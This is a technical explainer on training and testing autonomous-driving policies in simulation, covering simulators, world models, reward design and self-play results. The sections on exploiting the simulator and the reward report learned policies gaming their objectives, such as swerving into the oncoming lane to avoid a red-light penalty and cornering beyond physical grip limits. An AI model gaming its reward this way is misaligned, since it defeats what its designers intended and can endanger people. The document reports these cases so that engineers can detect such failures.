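Developers have the same problem when they test new software. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) gives an example from the Chinese company Baidu, in which an updated system changes lanes a second earlier than the old one. The recorded vehicles keep to their old paths, so the test result is meaningless. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient for the same reason and considers a closed loop essential for reinforcement learning. Replay is still useful for checking perception, such as whether new software detects a motorcycle in an old recording, because detection alone does not alter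 the traffic.

Baidu measured this effect by testing its robotaxi software in simulated scenes (Ban, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Apollo World*). In ordinary scenes, the software collided 7.7% of the time under replay and 1.1% of the time when other road users could react. In a set of traffic conflicts that always ended in a collision under replay, reactive traffic prevented 94% of the collisions.

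Most of the replay collisions therefore happened because the other vehicles could not respond. But the experiment does not show how real drivers would have responded, and the collision rate would also fall if simulated drivers got out of the way too readily. Ban and colleagues say they still lack a reliable way to distinguish a policy's errors from unrealistic reactions by the simulated traffic.

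### Five kinds of simulator

Simulators differ most in how they present the scene to the policy, and those with more realistic sensor data usually run more slowly. In the table, an agent step is one decision by one simulated road user.

| Kind | What the policy receives | Speed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract top-down simulator | Numbers for positions, speeds and road shape | TerraZero: 1.3 million agent steps a second on one server-grade graphics processor | No sensor data, so the policy does not learn to interpret images |
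| Simplified box world | Images made of plain boxes and strips | Gigapixel: 50,000 agent steps a second on one graphics processor | Perception has to adapt to real images afterwards |
| Hand-built 3D world | Rendered streets and simulated sensors | CARLA: tens of frames a second | Too slow for billions of steps |
| Scene reconstructed from recordings | Views of a real street | Too slow for large-scale self-play | Images break down away from the recorded route |
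| Generative world model | Newly generated sensor data | Real time in the faster versions | Scenes can drift or contain invented details |

At these speeds, a billion steps would take about 13 minutes in TerraZero and five and a half hours in Gigapixel. A single copy of CARLA running at 30 frames a second would need just over a year. Engineers can run many copies at once if they have enough computers.

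Published speeds also depend on the test conditions. GPUDrive's developers reported that their abstract simulator ran at about a million steps a second, while Wu and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own product, measured 22,000 in a configuration they consider realistic. Some of the fastest programs also gain speed by leaving things out. PufferDrive, for example, has no traffic lights and simulates only vehicles, so a policy trained there cannot learn to watch for pedestrians.

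Gigapixel adds images to PufferDrive. It draws road users as boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that a policy can learn robust driving without photorealistic images, as long as the images contain the information it needs for planning. They train the driving behaviour on these simple images and then adapt only the part of the network that interprets images. This approach assumes that the boxes omit nothing important, but a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder or a cyclist's raised arm can matter too.

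Reconstruction starts with data from a real drive, recorded by cameras and by lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until the rendered images match the recorded ones, and can then render views from nearby positions. But if the original car's sensors did not record the far side of a parked van, the program has no data for it. Such gaps are a particular problem for a learner, because exploring often means leaving the recorded route.

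### Simulated road users and the habits they teach

Even perfect images would not help if the other drivers behaved implausibly. The simplest approach is to have them follow fixed rules. One widely used rule for cars is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets the acceleration of a following car to

*A* × (1 − (*v*/*u*)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²)

Here *A* is its greatest acceleration, *v* its speed, *u* the speed it would like to drive, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *g* the gap it wants. The wanted gap is

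*g* = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *vT* + *vc*/(2√(*AB*))

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the gap it keeps at a standstill, *T* the time gap it prefers, *c* the closing speed and *B* a comfortable braking rate.

Suppose the learner, driving at 22 m/s, pulls out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 25 m/s whose desired speed is 30 m/s. With *A* = 1 m/s², *B* = 2 m/s², *T* = 1.5 s and *s*<sub>0</sub> = 2 m, the rule gives the car behind a desired gap of 66 metres and makes it brake at 19 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres allow. Unless engineers cap the braking, the learner learns that it can cut in almost anywhere. Even with a cap, every driver using the rule pays attention and reacts at once, so the learner gets no practice with distracted drivers.

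The second approach is to train a network on recordings to predict how each road user will move next. The simulated traffic then resembles the recorded traffic, so whatever is rare in the recordings is also rare in the simulation. Wu and colleagues note that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection, contains very few cyclists, so a learner trained in traffic modelled on it would seldom encounter one. They add that most imitation models respond little or not at all to the tested car, or respond less as a run goes on. In that case, the learner faces the same problems as with log replay.

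Imitation models also become less reliable when they have to continue from their own predictions. A small error puts a simulated car slightly off any recorded path, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors build up. Baidu therefore trained its traffic model first on recordings and then on its own predictions, which reduced its average position error over four seconds from 79 to 74 centimetres. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which penalised collisions, reduced the share of cases in which simulated road users collided with the tested car from 0.32% to 0.07%, but raised the position error to 78 centimetres. A policy trained in this more careful traffic might come to rely on other road users making room.

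In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive all or most of the vehicles. The vehicles react to one another, and the traffic becomes more skilful as the learner improves. But the copies can develop conventions that people do not share. If they all learn that the faster car goes first through a narrow gap, none of them practises with a human driver who expects the car already in the gap to have priority.

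Some researchers counter this by tying the policy to human recordings, which also limits how far it can explore beyond them. Others vary the drivers. Rowe and colleagues give each vehicle its own reward weights, so cautious and aggressive drivers share the road. TerraZero adds rule-based road users, including cars that wait at the kerb and pedestrians who cross where they should not. Such a mixture seems safest for training, because a habit that exploits one type of driver is likely to fail with another.

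### The Waymo World Model

A generative world model predicts what the car's sensors would record next, based on the scene so far and the car's actions. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos.

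According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from a company's own drives, which limits them to situations its cars have encountered. Genie 3's broader training lets the Waymo model generate scenes that the fleet has never observed. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Waymo's cars also need lidar data, so the company trained the model further to convert what it had learned from two-dimensional video into three-dimensional lidar output for Waymo's sensors.

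Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving action.** The scene responds to specific driving inputs. Engineers can take a drive in which the car gave way and find out whether it could safely have gone first.
- **Scene layout.** Engineers set the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Language.** A written prompt changes the weather or the time of day, or describes an entirely new scene.

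For the car behind the lorry, engineers could start with a recorded lane change, have the car pull out a second earlier, put a motorcycle in the gap and move the scene to a rainy evening. Waymo says its model keeps such altered drives realistic where a reconstruction would not. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

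Long scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow street, are harder to simulate because they need more computing and their quality is difficult to maintain. Waymo built a more efficient variant for such scenes, which it says needs far less computing and remains highly realistic. Its demonstrations include driving around a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane and passing motorcyclists on a steep street.

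These are the company's own descriptions. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also didn't give error rates, the amount of computing saved, or the length of the long scenes. The rarest scenes are the hardest to check, because nobody has lidar recordings of a car near a tornado to compare with the generated ones. An engineer can still learn from such a scene whether the software does something absurd, but handling the scene well is weak evidence that the software would cope with a real tornado.

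### Baidu's Apollo World

Baidu launched Apollo World in November 2026 and published far more technical detail. The system uses separate models to simulate traffic and sensor data. At each update, the traffic model predicts the next state of every road user from its past movement, its destination, the map and the tested car's latest action. The sensor model then generates data for ten cameras and four lidars. Baidu's robotaxi driving software receives these data and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. A vehicle model calculates the car's resulting movement, and the cycle repeats.

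Because of this separation, engineers can move a simulated cyclist and have all 14 sensors show the new position. They can also change the weather without moving any vehicles. Where Baidu has reconstructed a street from recordings, the generator can use the reconstruction as a guide to the real buildings and road markings.

The full version of the sensor model refines its output in 35 steps, while the version for closed-loop use takes four. With four steps, the average mismatch between generated and real lidar points rises from 28 to 33 centimetres. That average covers the whole scene, so the error in a particular cyclist's position could be much larger or smaller.

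Ban and colleagues also publish error rates for the road users the system adds to a scene. Among moving vehicles, 1.2% to 1.3% were off the road and 3.4% to 3.9% faced against traffic. About 2.3% of all added vehicles overlapped another road user. With 25 added vehicles per scene, that is roughly one overlapping vehicle in every two scenes. A learner needs protection from such cases because it could receive a penalty for a crash no driver could have prevented.

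Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) gives Baidu's figure of up to 100,000 simulated kilometres a day, as much as a test car with a safety driver covers in about three years. Matching that distance at an average of 30 km/h would take about 140 cars driving day and night. The simulator can also run complete trips, in which a late lane change or a missed gap affects what the car encounters later.

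Baidu has demonstrated testing in Apollo World more fully than learning. Reuters reports that the company already uses it to train robotaxis, while *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) says it is currently used for testing and validation. The technical paper shows the software responding to dangerous encounters and driving whole routes, but leaves policy learning to future work. It gives examples of whole routes but no error rates for them, and its main measurements of generated sensor data come from ten-second clips.

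### Other world models and the problem of drift

Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026) lists five properties that Baidu expects of a driving world model. The two essential ones are that the future follows from the past and that the scene responds to the car's actions. The others are physical accuracy, speed, and persistence, meaning that a long run stays stable and objects keep their details.

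Keeping objects persistent is difficult because a world model continues from images it has generated itself. A cyclist may disappear behind a bus and never reappear, and a policy trained on such scenes could learn that it doesn't need to wait for cyclists behind buses. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, calls long runs "fundamentally challenged" by instability and hallucination.

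Closed-loop use makes drift harder to control. As *HelloWorld* (2026) explains, the driving policy bases its decisions on generated images, while the world model continues from its own earlier output along a route nobody recorded, so both move further from the conditions of the original recording. *HelloWorld* trains its model on its own output to prepare it for this. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) adds a lasting memory of the background and of individual pedestrians and vehicles, so that they stay consistent throughout a run.

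Carmakers and chipmakers are building such models too. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) generates seven camera views for up to 45 seconds, and Xiaomi uses the model for closed-loop tests of its driving software. At 25 m/s, a car covers just over a kilometre in that time, enough for a lane change or a junction but not for a typical trip. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares driving on sensor data generated by Nvidia's real-time model with driving on data from a reconstructed scene. The policy, the traffic, the physics and the starting position are the same in both runs, so any consistent difference in the driving must come from the sensor data.

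Developers' claims about stability are hard to compare. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), another survey, found no standard measure of drift, so one team's "stable for 40 seconds" may mean something different from another's. It also found no analysis of how large the drift could become in the worst case. Image-quality scores are no substitute for a measure of drift, because a sharp, convincing image of a street can still be missing a cyclist. Developers could more usefully publish how often per hour of simulated driving road users vanish, appear from nowhere or jump to a new position.

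### Choosing what happens in the simulation

Because most real driving is uneventful, engineers select or create the situations that the learner most needs to practise.

One method is to alter recorded drives. In Apollo World, engineers can keep the starting positions from a real drive and change where other road users want to go or how aggressively they behave. When Ban and colleagues varied the aggressiveness in a set of crowded scenes, simulated road users collided with the tested car in 2.1% of cases at the most cautious setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. Because each scene starts from a real drive, its road layout and initial traffic are realistic. But the method explores only variations on what the fleet has already encountered.

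Simulators can also generate rare events. TerraZero takes only the road layout from real data and adds a random selection of parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. It also varies the size and handling of the vehicles from run to run, so one map provides an almost unlimited number of situations. Apollo World adds vehicles from side roads or from behind obstacles as the car drives, avoiding places where the car has already seen empty road.

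Generated events should occur at a sensible frequency as well as look plausible. If a fifth of simulated pedestrians step into the road, the learner may learn to crawl past every pavement. Engineers can mix rare events with ordinary driving, or give the rare events less weight in training.

In adversarial search, an optimisation program changes the behaviour of other road users, runs the simulation, and keeps the changes that bring the tested car closer to a crash. This finds weaknesses much faster than random variation, but the easiest way to cause a crash is often to make it unavoidable. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 25 m/s and another cuts in at 15 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the tested car needs a gap of 11.3 metres to slow to the other's speed without hitting it. If braking is its only option, a cut-in at 5 metres causes a crash whatever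 the policy does, so the learner gains nothing from it, while a cut-in at 50 metres is too easy. The most useful cases are just above 11.3 metres, where only a good policy avoids the crash.

Engineers therefore have to limit the search to behaviour that is plausible and that a good driver could survive. The safety function can help check the second condition, because a crash was avoidable if the car still had a verified action when the other vehicle began to cut in and that vehicle stayed within the assumed limits. The search can also find failures caused by faults in the simulator, such as a pedestrian who appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data. Someone has to examine the failures before the learner trains on them, or the policy will adapt to faults that do not exist on the road.

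## Training a driving policy in simulation at scale

Once the simulator and its scenes are ready, training proceeds in rounds. In each round, copies of the policy drive for a while, the simulator records their actions and rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The designers mainly choose the rewards, the variety of the traffic, the number of copies and the share of difficult situations.

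### Setting the rewards

Designers usually reward progress and penalise a short list of faults. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, list the rewards and penalties for a policy they hope to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25, and waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision at *v* metres per second subtracts up to 1 + 0.1*v*, so hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s subtracts 2, the reward for eight waypoints or about 40 seconds of driving. Running a red light subtracts up to 1, and harsh acceleration subtracts up to 0.01 for every tenth of a second. Small continuous rewards keep the car near the middle of its lane.

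These penalties are far smaller than the billion that a tolerable accident rate would require. A severe penalty setting also ends the drive after a crash, so the car loses its later rewards, but that does not close a gap of nine orders of magnitude. Rewards of this size make driving learnable but do not specify how safe it has to be.

### Varying the vehicles, roads and drivers

A policy trained on one road in one car learns behaviour specific to that road and car. To prevent this, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored the eight synthetic maps they used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gigaflow, their simulator developed at Apple, also varies the type of road user, from pedestrians to heavy trucks.

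Gigaflow varies the drivers by drawing separate reward weights for each one and giving those weights to the policy as an input. A driver with a low penalty for running red lights learns to run them, and a small number drive against traffic. The policy receives only the weights of the driver it is controlling, so it has to cope with other drivers whose habits are unknown. After training, engineers set the weights to those of a careful driver. Rowe and colleagues, for example, drew the collision weight from the range 0 to 3 during training and fixed it at 3 for testing.

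Sisask and colleagues also multiply every steering and acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy does not receive. The policy has to detect when the car turns too little, for example, and correct for it. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to commands in a more complicated way. Wu and colleagues instead give the policy information about how its vehicle responds. They hide the destination from 30% of the vehicles so that the policy also learns to follow the road without one.

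### Running many copies

Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. On one computer with eight graphics processors, it simulates 42 years of driving in an hour.

Camera images slow training down. Gigapixel, the box-world simulator of Rowe and colleagues, runs 50,000 agent steps a second on one graphics processor. Each step covers 0.1 seconds of driving, so a day of computing yields 120,000 driving hours. Their training run was much slower, because running and updating a large vision network takes far longer than drawing boxes. It completed 150 million steps in 36 hours on eight processors, or about 2,800 driving hours a day.

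These hours are counted separately for each vehicle, so 150 cars sitting in the same jam for an hour add 150 hours, although the learner has experienced only one jam.

### Updating the policy

Most of these projects use PPO. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from each state. The advantage *A* of an action is the amount by which the outcome beat the critic's prediction. If pulling out from behind the lorry turns out 0.3 better than predicted, PPO makes pulling out more likely in such states. It maximises the average of

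min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

where *ρ* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps *ρ* between the two limits. With *ε* = 0.2, a common setting, raising a probability of 0.10 beyond 0.12 brings no further gain in that update. The limit matters because the recorded experience comes from the old policy and says little about a very different one. Rowe and colleagues used batches of about half a million steps, so their 25-billion-step run went through roughly 48,000 batches.

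### Raising the share of hard cases

As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes orderly driving between junctions. The critic predicts the outcome of this driving correctly, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the samples, keeping those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Rowe and colleagues draw samples in proportion to the size of the advantage raised to the power 0.85, so a stretch of driving with four times the advantage is drawn about three times as often. Neither method requires anyone to define hard cases in advance.

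Oversampling distorts how often the learner encounters each situation. Wu and colleagues compensate by giving oversampled stretches less weight in the update. With full compensation, a stretch drawn five times as often as average counts one-fifth as much. They increase the compensation as training proceeds.

Engineers can also add hard cases by hand. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) moved the destinations in 13 test scenes behind the cars, which then had to turn round or reverse. Fewer than 2% of vehicles in the training data had to do this, and the policy's success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. After 15 minutes of further training on the 13 scenes, the rate returned to 100%. The researchers trained and tested on the same scenes, so the result shows how fast a policy can learn particular cases rather than how well it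 can turn round elsewhere.

### What self-play has achieved

At the start of self-play, all the cars drive at random and crash constantly. As they improve, they have to handle merges and junctions that random drivers would never reach. In Gigaflow, cars learned to take turns merging where lanes join and to make multi-point turns when an accident blocked the road, though nobody had programmed either manoeuvre.

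The full Gigaflow run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It cost less than $5 per million km in computing, or at most about $8,000 in total. The policy beat the best specialised systems on CARLA and on two benchmarks derived from recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any benchmark's data.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on the two recorded-traffic benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax. They attributed nine of the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, two to other vehicles running red lights, and none to the policy. They judged five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

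The headline failure rate is much lower, at one incident in 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km. As Sisask and colleagues note, this figure comes from a self-play evaluation, so all the other drivers were copies of the same policy. The Waymax scenes last between 8 and 14 seconds each, or about 100 to 170 hours of driving in total. Five avoidable collisions in that time is one every 20 to 34 hours. The two rates are not directly comparable, because benchmark scenes are harder than average traffic and some of the simulated drivers behaved erratically. But the rates differ by a factor of several thousand, which is a strong reason not to treat 17.5 years as a forecast for roads with human drivers.

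Smaller training runs can also produce competent driving policies. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy with only about 50,000 parameters for a day on one graphics processor. On 10,000 unseen scenes, 0.44% of vehicles collided on average, while leading imitation models collide in 5–6% of scenes. The 0.44% rate is slightly low because it includes parked cars that only had to stay where they were. The researchers estimate that their cars still crash about once every 30 minutes.

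A policy trained in TerraZero, Wu and colleagues' simulator, scored 94.19 out of 100 on val14, a nuPlan test of ordinary city driving, where Gigaflow's policy scored 93.8. The lead was larger on InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 on that test, and the best earlier system scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the randomly generated hazards in training. They used the same trained network for both tests but set its driving-style inputs separately for each. The policy's main weakness was slow progress rather than collisions.

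Such results are hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow recipe on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, training for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. Their two policies scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow's had scored 92 to 99. They were trained on much less driving (57 and 630 years), used networks a tenth of the size, and were not trained on CARLA's maps. Yet the better policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules, leaving the route and getting stuck.

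### From numbers to camera images

All these policies receive the positions and speeds of other road users as numbers. Rowe and colleagues used three stages to transfer what such a policy had learned to one that drives from camera images.

The first stage used reinforcement learning to train a small teacher network on numerical data. The network practised in self-play for 25 billion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or about 240 years of driving, which took 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The scenes started from 335,000 recorded nuPlan situations, and a tenth of the vehicles moved as they had in the recordings.

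In the second stage, a student with four simulated cameras learns to imitate the teacher. The student eventually drives all the vehicles, but the teacher does most of the driving at first and hands over gradually, because a beginner in control of every car would cause chaos. At each point the program copies the simulation, lets the teacher drive on from there for four seconds in the copy, and trains the student to plan the same path. A student that has drifted towards the kerb therefore gets a demonstration of how to return from that position. The program discards demonstrations in which the teacher crashes or leaves the road. In a comparison using a smaller network, imitation needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score.

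The third stage adapts perception to real images. The researchers paired about 100,000 real camera frames with box-world pictures of the same moments. They froze the part of the network that plans and adjusted the part that interprets images until a real frame produced nearly the same internal signals, and the same planned path, as its box-world counterpart. A simpler version of the student scored 33.2 on the benchmark described below. Its score fell to 18.5 without the matching of internal signals, and to 15.8 when the planning part was also free to change.

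The benchmark, HUGSIM, reconstructs real streets and renders what the car's cameras would record as it drives. Its score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. The table compares the student with the same planner trained on human trajectories, with and without extra simulated examples of recovering from mistakes.

| Difficulty | Self-play, no human trajectories | Human trajectories | Human trajectories and recovery examples |
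|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 |
| Medium | 51.9 | 34.6 | 50.3 |
| Hard | 19.1 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Extreme | 21.6 | 32.5 | 25.8 |
| Average | 38.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 |

The self-play student's lead over the planner trained on human trajectories comes almost entirely from the medium level. Adding recovery examples nearly eliminates the lead, which suggests that practice at correcting mistakes matters more than whether that practice comes from self-play.

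At the extreme level, other vehicles try to hit the tested car. After watching the runs, Rowe and colleagues concluded that the human-trained planner tends to drive fast and so happens to outrun its attackers, while the self-play student gives way and gets stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the human-trained planner collided at an average of 5.27 m/s and the student at 1.95 m/s, a speed at which a car has about one-seventh of the kinetic energy. The student's lower score at the extreme level therefore doesn't necessarily mean it drives more dangerously, but it does mean that an aggressive driver could bring the car to a halt.

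On NAVSIM-v2, a second benchmark that evaluates planned paths, the student scored 50.1. The human-trained planner scored 48.3, or 54.7 with recovery examples. The box world also limits what the student can learn. It contains no debris, weather or changes in lighting, and the teacher may react to a vehicle that the student's cameras cannot see, so the student has no visible cue for copying that reaction.

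*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates learning to drive from learning to see. Its teacher drove 2.4 billion km in the TerraZero simulator in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. Its student learns from 1.83 million real camera frames, about 51 hours of recordings, each paired with a numerical description of the scene, and never practises in simulation. For every frame, the student learns to give each possible action the same probability as the teacher does. It also learns which scenes the teacher treats as similar. The student scored 0.319 when trained on the action probabilities alone, 0.307 when trained on the similarities alone, and 0.490 when trained on both.

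The teacher, which drives from numerical data, scored 0.520, so the student kept most of its skill. The best published system in the comparison scored 0.452. Xiong and colleagues used 88 HUGSIM scenes and their own version of the score, so the student's 0.490 is not comparable with the 38.5 of Rowe and colleagues. The student is also weak at the extreme level, where it scored 0.150, compared with 0.255 for the best rival. Xiong and colleagues also report cautious driving that often fails to finish the route, and say that some attacking vehicles drive through other cars before reaching the car being tested.

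A third approach is to run reinforcement learning directly in reconstructed scenes. The policy practises with realistic images from the start, so it needs no separate adaptation from boxes to photographs. But rendering these scenes is slow. Rowe and colleagues found their fastest renderer about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM's, and a slowdown of that size would reduce 120,000 driving hours a day to 120. Developers therefore tend to use reconstructed scenes to refine a policy that has already learned by imitation, as Xiong and colleagues describe, so the result again depends on human recordings.

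### What crashing teaches and what recordings supply

Recordings of human driving contain few mistakes and almost no crashes, so a policy that imitates them learns what a good driver does when the car is well positioned, but not how to recover after drifting towards the road edge.

Rowe and colleagues illustrate this with two scenes. In the first, a car ahead slows to a stop. The imitating planner keeps its speed and hits the car, while the self-play student slows down and steers around it. In the second, the vehicle starts close to the road edge. The imitating planner turns too little and leaves the road, while the student slows down and returns to its lane. In their simulator, imitation stopped improving after about 100 million steps, but copying the teacher in self-play continued to help.

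*SPACeR* (2025) combines self-play with imitation of real drivers. It rewards self-play drivers for actions to which a model trained on recordings of human driving gives a high probability. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with others on recorded Waymo scenes. Each method simulated the next eight seconds of a scene 32 times, and the table shows the average distance between a vehicle's recorded path and the closest of the 32 simulated paths.

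| Method | Use of human driving | Distance from recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | Learns directly from recordings | 1.47 m | 6.0% |
| SPACeR | Self-play with a human-trained reference model | 4.10 m | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 6.07 m | 0.6% |
| Plain self-play with PPO | None | 12.73 m | 3.8% |

The imitation model drives most like the people in the recordings but crashes ten times as often as TerraZero's policy. A driver can safely choose a different speed or take a different turn, so a large distance from the recorded path is not in itself a fault. But other road users base their decisions on what drivers usually do.

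Maps include some local driving conventions. Wu and colleagues trained a policy only on American roads and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. Lane directions in the map were enough for the policy to keep to the correct side.

Priority rules are harder to learn if neither the map nor the reward contains them. At an American four-way stop, drivers go in the order in which they arrived. The Tartu policy had learned to yield at junctions but received no reward for stopping at stop signs. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop. An engineer can add a penalty for breaking a written rule, but unwritten habits, such as how long a driver waits before taking a gap left by someone else, are more practical to learn from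 recordings. Rowe and colleagues expect the most capable policies for real roads to learn from both self-play and human data.

### Exploiting errors in the simulator

A learner increases its reward by any means the simulator allows, including ones that are impossible on a real road. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends faster than any real car could because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The researchers then gave each car a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the maximum speed is then 42 to 57 km/h, depending on the coefficient, and a car that enters faster runs wide. Even the lowest coefficient allows braking at nearly 7 m/s², so these cars never train on slippery roads.

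Engineers can detect when a policy exploits a simulator error by checking whether speeds and accelerations stay within physical limits. A sharp drop in performance in a second simulator is another sign, because the two simulators are unlikely to have the same error.

### Exploiting the reward

The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty for crossing the line by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of it. This could reduce their total penalty because crossing the line incurred a penalty of up to 1, while driving against the lane direction incurred at most 0.025 per step, or about 0.5 over a two-second detour.

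The researchers found this by watching recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA, which does not rely on the same line. About 16% were detours of this kind. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not. Counting violations alone would not have distinguished the dangerous detours from the cases caused by this difference in definitions.

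A missing penalty can look similar. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car had no one to yield to. In another 24%, the car stopped for other traffic but in the wrong place. The remaining 14% created dangerous situations.

Wu and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit val14's scoring by driving far more cautiously than people do. A low collision rate combined with slow progress or unusual speeds is a sign of this, so they also measure how closely the driving resembles human traffic.

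### Driving that other people cannot predict

*SPACeR* warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. This problem stays hidden in self-play until other drivers replace the copies of the policy. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but neither moved to clear the road. If a policy gets stuck or collides more often as soon as rule-based or recorded drivers replace its copies, it has probably come to rely on the copies' cooperation.

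*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests whether a small amount of human driving data improves a policy trained by self-play. With 100 training maps, adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the policy's at-fault collision rate among rule-based drivers from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without human data reduced the rate to 3.2%, so a greater variety of roads prevented more collisions than human examples did. However, collision rates do not measure predictability, since a driver can avoid every crash and still force others to brake.

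### Forgetting ordinary driving

A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so training it mainly on emergencies can change how it drives on an empty road. It might brake for pedestrians who are only standing on the pavement, or leave such large gaps that it never merges. The 15-minute training on 13 scenes by Cornelisse and colleagues carries this risk, and success on those scenes cannot rule it out.

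The clearest sign that training on rare cases is harming ordinary driving would be a falling score on ordinary drives while the score on rare cases rises. Engineers can check for this by testing the policy on a fixed set of each throughout training. TerraZero's high scores on val14 and InterPlan suggest that a policy can learn both kinds of driving when its training mixes them. Mixing is therefore a safer default than a final phase devoted only to rare cases, although a direct comparison of the two schedules would be better evidence.

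## How far simulation results hold on the road

A policy that does well on both ordinary and rare drives may have been tested only in simulation. Differences between the simulator and the road can then mislead its developers in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call false confidence and false alarms. A simulator that is easier than the road produces false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail in real traffic. False alarms come from faults in the simulator, and engineers spend time on failures that no real car would have.

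Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. About three-quarters of these try to narrow it, but only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as both the accuracy of the sensor data and the resulting driving. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether a more realistic simulator also gives more reliable test results.

### Where simulator and road differ

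Simulated sensor data can differ from real data in ways that a person would hardly notice but that affect the driving software. Suppose a lorry on a wet motorway throws up spray, and the lidar of the car behind records the droplets as a solid object. If the simulator leaves out spray, the policy never trains on these false readings, and the real car may brake unnecessarily. To test for such differences, engineers recreate a recorded scene in the simulator, run the same perception software on both versions and compare what it detects. Comparing how the images look is not enough, because much of the driving learned in Rowe and colleagues' plain box world carried over to realistic images.

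Errors in the simulated vehicle dynamics change where the car ends up. Simulated brakes may respond at once, whereas real ones need time to build up pressure, and a delay of 0.2 seconds at 30 m/s adds 6 metres to the stopping distance. Slow software has the same effect, because a simulator can pause until the program has finished but a real car keeps moving. Engineers can test the simulated dynamics by sending the same steering and braking commands to the simulated car and to the real one on a track, then comparing the two paths. The paths have to match closely, whereas conformance testing only requires the safety layer's model to include the real path.

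Simulated people may be more attentive or polite than real ones, so the policy may pull out into gaps that are too small unless the other driver slows down, which a driver looking at a phone will not do. A single recording cannot show whether a simulated reaction is realistic, because the same driver might react differently the next day. Engineers therefore compare whole distributions from simulated and real traffic, such as the gaps people accept, their reaction times and the frequency of near misses.

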